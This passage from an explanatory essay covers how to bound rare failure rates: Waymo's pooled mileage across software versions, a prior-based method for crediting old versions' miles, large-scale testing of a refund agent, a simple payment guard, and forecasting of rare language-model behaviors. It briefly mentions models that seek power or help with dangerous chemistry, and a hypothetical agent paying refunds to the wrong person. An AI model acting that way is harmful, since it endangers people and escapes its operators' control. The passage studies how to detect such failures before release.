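The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but doesn't determine its size. Both results agree with RAND's calculation that learning about deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo collected those miles by carrying passengers, after regulators and the company had decided that the cars were safe enough.

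### Whether miles from old versions count

No single version of Waymo's software drove all 271 million miles. Waymo defends adding them together by arguing that smaller groups of miles would give less statistical power. It notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often combine cars from different manufacturers. It also points out that more than half of its miles are recent. Understanding AI gives the total in September 2025 as 127 million, which implies that Waymo has driven about 144 million miles since then.

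Pooling can show how the service has affected safety so far, but not whether the current version is safe. If earlier versions drove 260 million miles with a tenth of the human rate of fatal crashes, and the latest drove 11 million at ten times the human rate, the pooled rate would still be only half the human rate. If a version drives 17 million miles in a month of use without a fatal crash, its own record only puts an upper limit on its rate of about 18 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or eight times the human rate.

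Waymo accepts the distinction. It evaluates each new version before release through what it calls a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests and analysis. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process has worked.

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to count an old version's miles as partial evidence that a new version is safe. The assessor states the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure, enough to show with 95% probability that it is as safe as a human driver.

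| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessment of the old version started from a 90% prior belief that it met a very strict goal, while the assessment of the new one starts from only a weaker belief about how it compares with the old. A safety record therefore loses its value quickly when an update might have done harm.

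### Digital agents

Testing a software agent can avoid the long wait in the RAND problem, because many runs can happen at once. Suppose the refund company wants 95% confidence that its agent pays money to a stranger less than once in a million requests. It needs to run about 3 million different test cases without such a payment. If each run takes five minutes and the company can do 1,000 at once, the test takes just over ten days. At $2 a run it costs $6 million, which most companies can't afford but the developer of a widely used model could.

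Time still matters because a vendor may replace the model within weeks. The company then has to repeat the test or justify a strong belief that the new model is no worse.

Finding the cases is the larger difficulty. With 10,000 real requests a month, the company would need 25 years to collect 3 million, so it would have to generate most of them. Suppose its generator never produces a request in which two customers share a name and an address. If one real request in 100,000 is like this and the agent pays the wrong person every time it gets one, the true failure rate is at least ten times the limit, yet the agent could still pass all 3 million tests.

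For the worst failures, the company can use a cheaper safeguard, similar to a car's backup system. A small program between the agent and the payment system can block any payment that goes to a card other than the one used for the order or exceeds the amount paid. Engineers can test or even formally verify a program this simple, and it keeps working when the model changes. The program doesn't stop the agent from refunding an order that the policy excludes, but that error is smaller and common enough to measure.

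### Forecasting from smaller tests

Erik Jones and colleagues proposed another method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), for extrapolating from a small test to a much larger number of queries. A test with no failures is still informative, because some queries come closer to producing one than others. The method estimates, for each query, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. It then uses extreme value statistics, also used to predict rare floods, to forecast the largest such probability among many more queries.

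Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in a million chance. A tester who saw only passes and failures would almost certainly see no failures in either set. The trend suggests that a few million queries will include some with a much higher chance, so the developer can look for the cause before release.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict whether behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power would appear in up to a thousand times as many queries as the test used. This is evidence that a test can provide measurable warning of some rare failures.

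However, the forecast is an extrapolation, not an upper confidence bound. It assumes that the trend continues and that later queries come from the same population as the tested ones. For example, the test may never have sampled requests involving two customers at one address, and its results would then give no evidence about failures on such requests. The method is also harder to apply to agents. A language model computes the probability of a particular sentence, but the probability that a long run ends in a wrong payment also depends on what the tools return, so testers would have to estimate it from many repeated runs.
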